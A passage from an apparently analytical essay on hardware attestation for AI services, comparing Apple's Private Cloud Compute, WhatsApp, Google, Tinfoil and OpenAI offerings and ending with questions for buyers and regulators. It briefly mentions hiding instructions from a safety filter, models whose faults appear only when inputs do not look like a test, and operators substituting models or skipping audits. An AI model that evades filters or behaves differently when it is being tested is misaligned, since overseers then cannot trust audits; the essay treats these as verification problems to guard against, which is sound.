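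This is a strong argument for open filters. When a filter is open, anyone can run the version identified in the attestation and look for harmful text it lets through, whereas nobody can test a developer's promise of "industry-leading safety". In the funding case, a researcher who found a way to hide instructions from the agency's filter would know which scores to recheck if the agency had logged the filter's digest with each score. Attackers can also study an open filter's code, but the dishonest developer in Jin and colleagues' example already has it.

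The argument is weaker for secret tests. The applicant can learn that the model passed a test with a certain digest, but not whether the questions were any good. She has to rely on the auditor and the regulator, who in Attestable Audits agree on the test beforehand. Schnabl and colleagues offer a partial remedy, in which a user who gets a harmful answer can show its attestation to the regulator as proof that the answer came from a model that passed the audit. The regulator can then have the test improved.

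The auditor could also publish old questions once it has replaced them. Anyone could then hash them to confirm that they were the ones used in the audit, and the applicant could see whether they covered cases like hers. The delay would be acceptable for many appeals, but not for a danger that needs a quick response.

None of this helps if an unknown input corrupts memory, because the check that ran may then differ from the one in the published code. Outsiders also can't easily find a fault that appears only when a model's inputs don't look like a test. But they can find many ordinary faults in an open filter, so the attestation is useful even though it does not prove safety.

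### What regulators can require

Ansari rates how soon regulators could use each of twenty ways to govern AI systems in operation. The ratings rest on what Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI documented in May 2026. Three of the twenty concern attestation or testing:

| Mechanism | Rating | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation that a model ran in a TEE | Near-term, about 2 to 3 years | None of the four companies offers it through its model API |
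| A certificate tying each output to its input, weights and TEE | Needs research, about 5 to 10 years | No company has a product |
| Reports on safety and capability tests | Available now as ordinary reports; needs research as signed evidence | No company signs its results cryptographically |

Ansari concludes that companies' product decisions, not missing technology, are holding back attestation of the first kind, and that offering it would be the cheapest single improvement. Assuming companies offer it, TEE attestation is one of only two mechanisms rated adequate against a dishonest operator with moderate resources, along with signing an agent's tool calls.

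The gap may already be smaller than the ratings suggest. Ansari left out Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service because it largely duplicates OpenAI's. But Bicakci describes a Microsoft service that runs a language model in a TDX virtual machine and publishes which versions of the model, serving software and system prompt it has approved. The estimate of five to ten years for certificates on individual outputs also looks pessimistic, since PAL\*M has already produced them for a model with 8 billion parameters. Ansari chose the more cautious rating when in doubt. A second person independently rated seven of the twenty mechanisms and agreed on five.

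Test reports are the weakest of the three as evidence. Ansari first rates them adequate for detecting that someone has altered a model, but then marks that rating for reconsideration, because a company can skip the test, substitute another model or publish only favourable results. An attested audit prevents the substitution, but a regulator has to require the test and insist on seeing every result to prevent skipped tests and selective publication.

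The usefulness of attestation also depends on who can act as an independent verifier. Ansari considers it a supporting tool for a national regulator, which can impose requirements on companies directly, and a main tool under an international agreement, where member countries can set up a verification authority they all recognise. Ansari rates it as blocked in a purely voluntary industry scheme, because the companies being checked would also set the standards. A scheme with accredited laboratories or independent auditors could earn a better rating.

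## Judging AI services that offer attestation

Apple, Google and Meta run AI features on servers that use attestation, and OpenAI is testing a similar service with business customers. These services are mainly meant to keep prompts private, even from the company that runs the model. The essay *private ai clouds are the future of inference* mentions a copyright lawsuit by the New York Times that compelled OpenAI to produce 20 million user chats. A company that cannot read its users' chats would have little to produce in such a lawsuit.

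To keep a prompt private, the user's device has to check the server before sending anything, and nobody else needs to see the evidence. The applicant, however, needs evidence that covers the answer as well as the server and that a review panel can check months later.

Suppose an official at an agency uses one of these services to score a researcher's proposal. His computer checks the server's attestation, sends the proposal and gets back a score of 72. He then enters 62 in her file. As promised, the company that runs the service never saw her unpublished research, but she has no evidence of what score the model gave.

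Each service therefore needs separate assessments of how far outsiders can check its promise of privacy and whether it gives the user a portable proof. A portable proof here means a signed record that anyone can check later to confirm which model wrote an answer.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Private Cloud Compute (PCC) handles requests that are too demanding for the AI models on an iPhone, iPad or Mac. Apple introduced it in 2024, using its own chips and a reduced version of its own operating systems. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, a request goes through these steps:

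1. Apple enters the measurements of each software release in an append-only log.
2. The user's device contacts the service through a relay that another company runs, which hides the device's internet address. It also presents a single-use credential, which shows that it may use the service but not whose device it is.
3. A load balancer suggests a few servers. The device checks the certificate that Apple issued for each one and compares the server's attested measurements with the log.
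4. The device encrypts the request so that only the servers that passed can decrypt it. A server with unlogged software never gets a usable key.
5. The server answers and deletes the request.

The device encrypts to keys it has already checked, much as Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest, so the relay and load balancer receive only ciphertext.

Apple publishes the software image of every production release of Private Cloud Compute. It has also released source code for some components, including the one that creates and checks attestations. Outsiders can therefore inspect the software but cannot rebuild all of it from source. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes tools that let anyone with a suitable Mac list the logged releases, check that the log is consistent, and run a release in a virtual machine.

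Apple promises to publish each image within 90 days of logging it, and sooner in some cases. Devices require only that a release be in the log, so a harmful release could process requests for weeks before any outsider had the image. The logged digest would help prove the harm afterwards but not prevent it. Apple also names no independent witnesses in its posts, so a researcher who finds the log consistent cannot on her own rule out a split view.

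Apple's threat model is broader than Intel's or AMD's because it includes skilled attackers with physical access to a server. Apple photographs the components at high resolution during manufacture, seals each server with a tamper switch, and checks it again in the data centre while an outside observer watches. The server gets its certificate only after these steps. Apple has also commissioned an independent examination of its controls over this process.

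Apple assumes that someone may still break into a few servers, so it tries to stop attackers from choosing whose requests they receive. The load balancer receives no information that identifies the user, and each request goes to only a few servers. This would help a politician whom a spy agency wanted to target, but not an applicant who suspects the organization that sent the request.

The main objection to PCC is that one company, Apple, makes the chip, writes the software, runs the service and publishes the log. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) points out that Apple effectively owns the attestation keys, which limits what attestation can guarantee to users. PCC protects well against a rogue employee or a burglar, but less well against a decision by Apple.

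Outsiders have found at least one serious flaw. Drinor Selmanaj, founder of the security company Sentry, was working in Apple's research environment when he found an error in the program that prepares a server as it starts (CVE-2026-20685). Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) explains that an attacker could use the error to write files with the highest system privileges and send telemetry about AI requests to another machine. Belfiore (2026), in *Il reçoit 150 000 dollars pour avoir réussi à hacker Apple*, reports that Selmanaj received $150,000. That is the most Apple offered in its 2024 price list for exposing sensitive information about users from a privileged position in the network.

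The faulty program was part of the software Apple had published, so checking it against the log could not have revealed the error. Publication allowed someone outside Apple to find it. A service that publishes nothing may have no known errors only because outsiders could not inspect its software.

### Apple's software in Google's data centres

In June 2026 Apple extended PCC to Google's cloud for tasks such as complex reasoning and tool use. These servers have Intel processors with TDX, NVIDIA GPUs and Google's Titan security chip. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* states that Apple's devices will still trust only software images that Apple has approved, and that Apple will publish these images too.

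Apple added two safeguards for hardware it does not own. It keeps an append-only ledger of all the Google hardware in the system, and it requires attestation based on at least two independent vendors for any component that could leak user data. Requiring two vendors is a sensible precaution after TEE.fail, where one stolen Intel key was enough to forge attestations. How much it helps depends on whether each vendor's evidence can be trusted without the other's. Apple left further technical detail for a conference talk and a later update to its security guide.

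InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time* (2026) overstates the result by describing it as cryptographic proof that no operator can access the data. The evidence still depends on hardware in buildings that Google controls, and Apple said it would phase in the full set of protections over the summer.

InfoQ also quotes Jonathan Sandhu, a systems architect, who asked what would happen if a government made a demand of Google that it could not make of Apple. The question is fair, because Google could be forced to let someone tamper with a server. Google could not simply install different software, because Apple's devices would reject it.

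In *Private Cloud Compute trust model across multiple cloud vendors*, a developer on Apple's forum raised the related question of what evidence would show where PCC had processed a particular request. Organisations that must keep data in a certain country would need to know where it was processed.

Apple's posts don't describe a portable proof. The security guide has an appendix on an Apple Intelligence Report. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' documents, has a contents list for the guide that describes the report as transparency data on the user's device. The report may help a user see what her device did. But she controls the device, so a panel would have no reason to accept the report as proof of an answer unless the server had signed that answer.

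The same list shows that PCC now runs agents across several servers, and that the servers check each other's attestations on behalf of the user's device. A portable proof of an agent's answer would therefore have to cover every server involved, including some that the device never checked itself.

### WhatsApp's Private Processing

WhatsApp encrypts messages so that Meta cannot read them. Its Private Processing system lets users apply AI features such as summaries without giving up that protection. Much of what outsiders know about the system comes from published assessments by two security firms that Meta hired.

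Trail of Bits found the two measurement gaps described earlier, and Meta has since fixed them. Either gap could have let someone read users' messages while attestation still succeeded. Rebuilding the full images remained difficult for outsiders.

Cloudflare keeps the log of prompt hashes for message summaries, so Meta cannot remove an old entry without Cloudflare's help. Someone still has to obtain the prompts themselves and judge them.

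The security of the connection between the user and the server is less settled, because the September 2026 draft by Sardar and colleagues still lists that connection as vulnerable to relay attacks like CVE-2026-33697.

A user has no known way to prove to someone else what the model wrote. If a summary changed "I can't approve this" to "I can approve this", she could show a screenshot, but the attestation her phone had checked would not prove that the model wrote those words. Cloudflare's log could at most help show which instructions Meta had approved for summaries.

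### Google's Private AI Compute

Private AI Compute runs Google's Gemini models for features on phones. When it launched in November 2025, it used attestation in a different way from PCC, because Google's own systems checked the servers on the user's behalf. Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025), in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, a review by NCC Group, describe the chain:

1. The phone's software contains a public key and encrypts the user's data so that only the holder of the matching private key can read it.
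2. Google's key service, Keystore, holds that private key.
3. The server that receives the data sends its attestation report to Borg Prime, the system that manages all tasks on Google's network. If the report is in order, Borg Prime issues a temporary token.
4. Keystore decrypts the data only for a server with such a token.

If a rogue administrator modified the server, it would fail attestation and receive no token. But Google as a company could have Borg Prime issue a token to a modified server that copied everything. The phone would not detect this, because it does not check the attestation report itself. Anderson and colleagues accept this limit because Google also designs the chips that run the model and could build a leak into those. Methods that compute on encrypted data would remove the need to trust the chip maker, but they are far too slow for AI models.

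This defends the aim reasonably well, but the design less well. A company that makes the chips can always cheat, but cheating through a chip takes years and many people, while issuing a false token takes one decision. A public log and a check on the phone would make false tokens visible.

Ten consultants spent 100 person-days on the review but did not examine the phone apps or the AMD-based platform for confidential computing. Their most interesting finding was that, under certain conditions, someone could use the timing of requests to work out who had sent them, despite the relay that hides users' internet addresses. They rated this hard to exploit, and Google replied that traffic from many users hides the pattern. The finding still matters because the relay would be a user's only protection if Google approved a modified server and tried to single her out.

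At that time, Google published digests of the server programs before using them and promised to let experts inspect the programs and the attestation evidence later. Outsiders who have only a digest can tell that a program has changed, but not what changed in it.

Google has since moved closer to Apple's approach. In September 2026, Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (2026) announced that the service would be able to remember information between sessions. Help Net Security's *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users* (2026) reports that Google also published an updated technical brief, the results of an independent audit, and a tamper-proof public record of its server software. Devices "will be able to" check the software before they send data. This check is the most important change, and a buyer should find out whether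 the devices in use can perform it yet.

The new memory also means a flaw could expose more data. Until now the service erased everything when a task ended, so a flaw exposed only the requests processed while it existed. With memory, the server temporarily decrypts information stored from earlier sessions. Google keeps the decryption keys on users' devices, which protects the stored data between tasks but not from a flaw in the program that reads it.

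Neither the review nor Help Net Security's report of the September announcement describes a portable proof. Such a proof would also have to cover the separate server that filters each answer for copyrighted text and violations of Google's policies, because a signature from the model's server alone would not show what the user received.

### Tinfoil and sol pbc

The AI host Tinfoil publishes all the code for its environment, so outsiders can inspect more of it than of PCC. Tinfoil says the code that runs inside the TEE fits in a few files.

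Each entry that GitHub's servers sign in Sigstore's public log records the exact source version and the tools that compiled it. If the entry's measurement differs from the one in the attestation report, the customer's software does not use the server.

The log's operator is independent of Tinfoil, which is an advantage over PCC. But an attacker who took over Tinfoil's GitHub account could publish a malicious version with a valid log entry, and customers' software would accept it. To catch this, somebody has to notice the entry and read the code behind it. Tinfoil's description, last updated in September 2025, mentions no outside audit.

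According to *confidential processing* (jer and extro, 2026), the journal app maker sol pbc keeps the reference values in its app's open-source code, so it cannot change which servers the app accepts without visibly releasing a new version to everyone. The app checks evidence from the AMD processor, a virtual TPM and the NVIDIA GPU, and rejects firmware below a minimum version. If any check fails, it sends nothing. Keeping the values in the app makes secret changes harder, but an urgent server update has to wait until users have updated the app.

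Tinfoil's description mentions no record for each answer. But Tinfoil also hosts customers' own programs, so the agency could install one that signs its answers, as AIR specifies. That makes a host like this a better starting point for contested decisions than PCC or Private AI Compute, where the customer cannot change what the server returns. If the agency used an open-weight model and kept the seed and settings, an expert could also rerun a disputed answer without anyone's permission. The same is true of sol pbc's service, because its model is small enough to run on many of its users' computers.

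### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

With Private Safety Processing, OpenAI made a promise before it gave outsiders the evidence to check that promise. Some of its business customers have Zero Data Retention, which means OpenAI does not keep their prompts or answers after processing them. This makes it hard to notice misuse spread over several conversations. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* gives an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software, and later asks in another conversation about remote access and the tools that can detect it. Each question by itself looks like ordinary research.

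Anthropic responded to the same problem by requiring 30-day retention for its most capable models, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (19 August 2026) proposes an automated system that looks for patterns across conversations without showing the conversations to OpenAI's staff. The content stays on the customer's infrastructure, or on OpenAI's under encryption keys that the customer controls. When the system finds possible misuse, the customer gets the full alert and OpenAI gets only the alert's category and severity. Images that may show child sexual abuse are an exception, because US law requires OpenAI to report them.

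OpenAI planned to publish a technical white paper in September. The Next Web noted that, until then, outsiders could not check whether the system really ran without OpenAI's staff reading the content. The rollout began in September, according to the Russian news report *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026), which does not mention a white paper. Public searches in early December did not find one either, although OpenAI may have given it to customers.

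On the public evidence, outsiders can verify very little. A customer can see the alerts in its own systems, but it cannot confirm that OpenAI receives only a category and a severity. For that, it would need a published measurement of the safety program, a way to inspect the program, and an attestation report that covers it. A log of every signal, as in CORDE, would also help by letting the customer compare its own alerts with what OpenAI received.

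None of this suggests that OpenAI's description is false. But a buyer choosing between the two companies now has to compare OpenAI's promise not to look at the data with Anthropic's open statement that it will keep the data. The difference may soon narrow because, according to the Russian report, Anthropic has opened a beta version of safeguards that let business customers keep their own data.

Appeals are a harder problem. Tetali, who leads the OpenAI team that builds this kind of infrastructure, lists them among the challenges of such systems in *Improving Safety with Privacy*, along with incidents and software updates. A customer who thinks the system has flagged it wrongly can choose to show OpenAI the conversations. But OpenAI has not seen them before, so it cannot tell whether the customer has removed the incriminating parts. Including a salted digest of the content in the original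 signal would let OpenAI check for this without revealing the text in advance.

OpenAI's Private Safety Processing checks for misuse. It does not prove who wrote an answer, and OpenAI has announced no portable proof as part of it. A separate product, Private Inference, would keep prompts and answers encrypted on isolated hardware while the model works on them. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI presented the product on 29 September and began a pilot with a small group of customers in November. OpenAI has given no date for a wider release.

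### What a portable proof would add

If a service already attests its servers, the program in the TEE would only have to sign a record of the answer, and the user would have to keep it. The service could still delete everything it holds, because the user would have the only copy of the record.

A privacy service might hesitate to issue signed records because one stolen from a user's phone would prove what she had asked, whereas she could deny an unsigned chat. Records signed with a shared key could also be linked to each other. The service could reduce both problems by issuing a record only on request and using a new key each time. A person drafting a private letter would probably not want such a record, but an agency scoring grants should insist on one.

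The lack of a common format is another obstacle. OPAQUE (2026) warns that each vendor is developing its own kind of evidence and that customers will be unable to compare the results. OPAQUE develops TRACE and so has an interest in a common standard, but the five services here support its point. An auditor who had learned to check PCC would have to relearn almost everything to check Private AI Compute.

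| Service | What is public | Who can inspect or rebuild it | Log | What outsiders found | Portable proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private Cloud Compute | Every software image, some source code | Anyone can inspect and run the images, but not rebuild them all | Apple publishes it; anyone can check consistency | Flaw at server start-up | None described |
| Private Processing | Outside assessments | Full rebuilding was still difficult at the last audit | Cloudflare keeps prompt hashes | Gaps in the measurement, now fixed; relay attacks | None known |
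| Private AI Compute | Technical brief, audits, record of server software | Google promised inspection by experts in 2025 | Google publishes it | Timing could reveal users; Google could approve a modified server | None described |
| Tinfoil | All code of its environment | Anyone can read the code; exact rebuilding was unfinished in 2025 | Sigstore runs it | No audit named | None described, but customers could add one |
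| Private Safety Processing | OpenAI's announcement | Nobody, on the public evidence | None announced | Nothing published | None announced |

For private prompts, PCC has the best public evidence of the five, because outsiders can run the software and users' devices refuse anything not in the log. For a contested grant, none of the five is enough as it stands.

### Questions for a buyer, auditor or regulator

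Each of these questions comes from a weakness already found in a real system. A buyer can ask the provider these questions, an auditor should ask for a demonstration of each answer, and a regulator could require the provider to publish the answers.

1. Can outsiders run the software that handles real requests? Selmanaj found the flaw in PCC because Apple lets them.
2. What can the operator load after the hardware has taken its measurement? In WhatsApp's system, it could have been malicious code.
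3. Does the user's own device check the server? In Google's 2025 design it did not, so Google could have approved a modified server without the user's knowledge.
4. Does the attestation report belong to this connection? Several products accepted a genuine report from one machine while the client was sending its data to another.
5. How soon does the service reject outdated firmware? Google Cloud's *release notes* disclosed a vulnerability in Intel's TDX firmware on 11 August 2026. They do not say whether it affected PCC, which uses TDX on Google's cloud.
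6. Who can open the server, and how many vendors' keys would a forger need? With dstack, one stolen Intel key was enough to make unprotected applications pass NVIDIA's checks as well.
7. Who reads the log, and who has to act on a warning? The false certificates for Cloudflare's 1.1.1.1 were in public logs for more than 18 months before anyone raised the alarm.
8. Can the customer prove later which model wrote a particular answer? In 11 of 24 tests of resellers, the answers resembled those of a different model from the one advertised.
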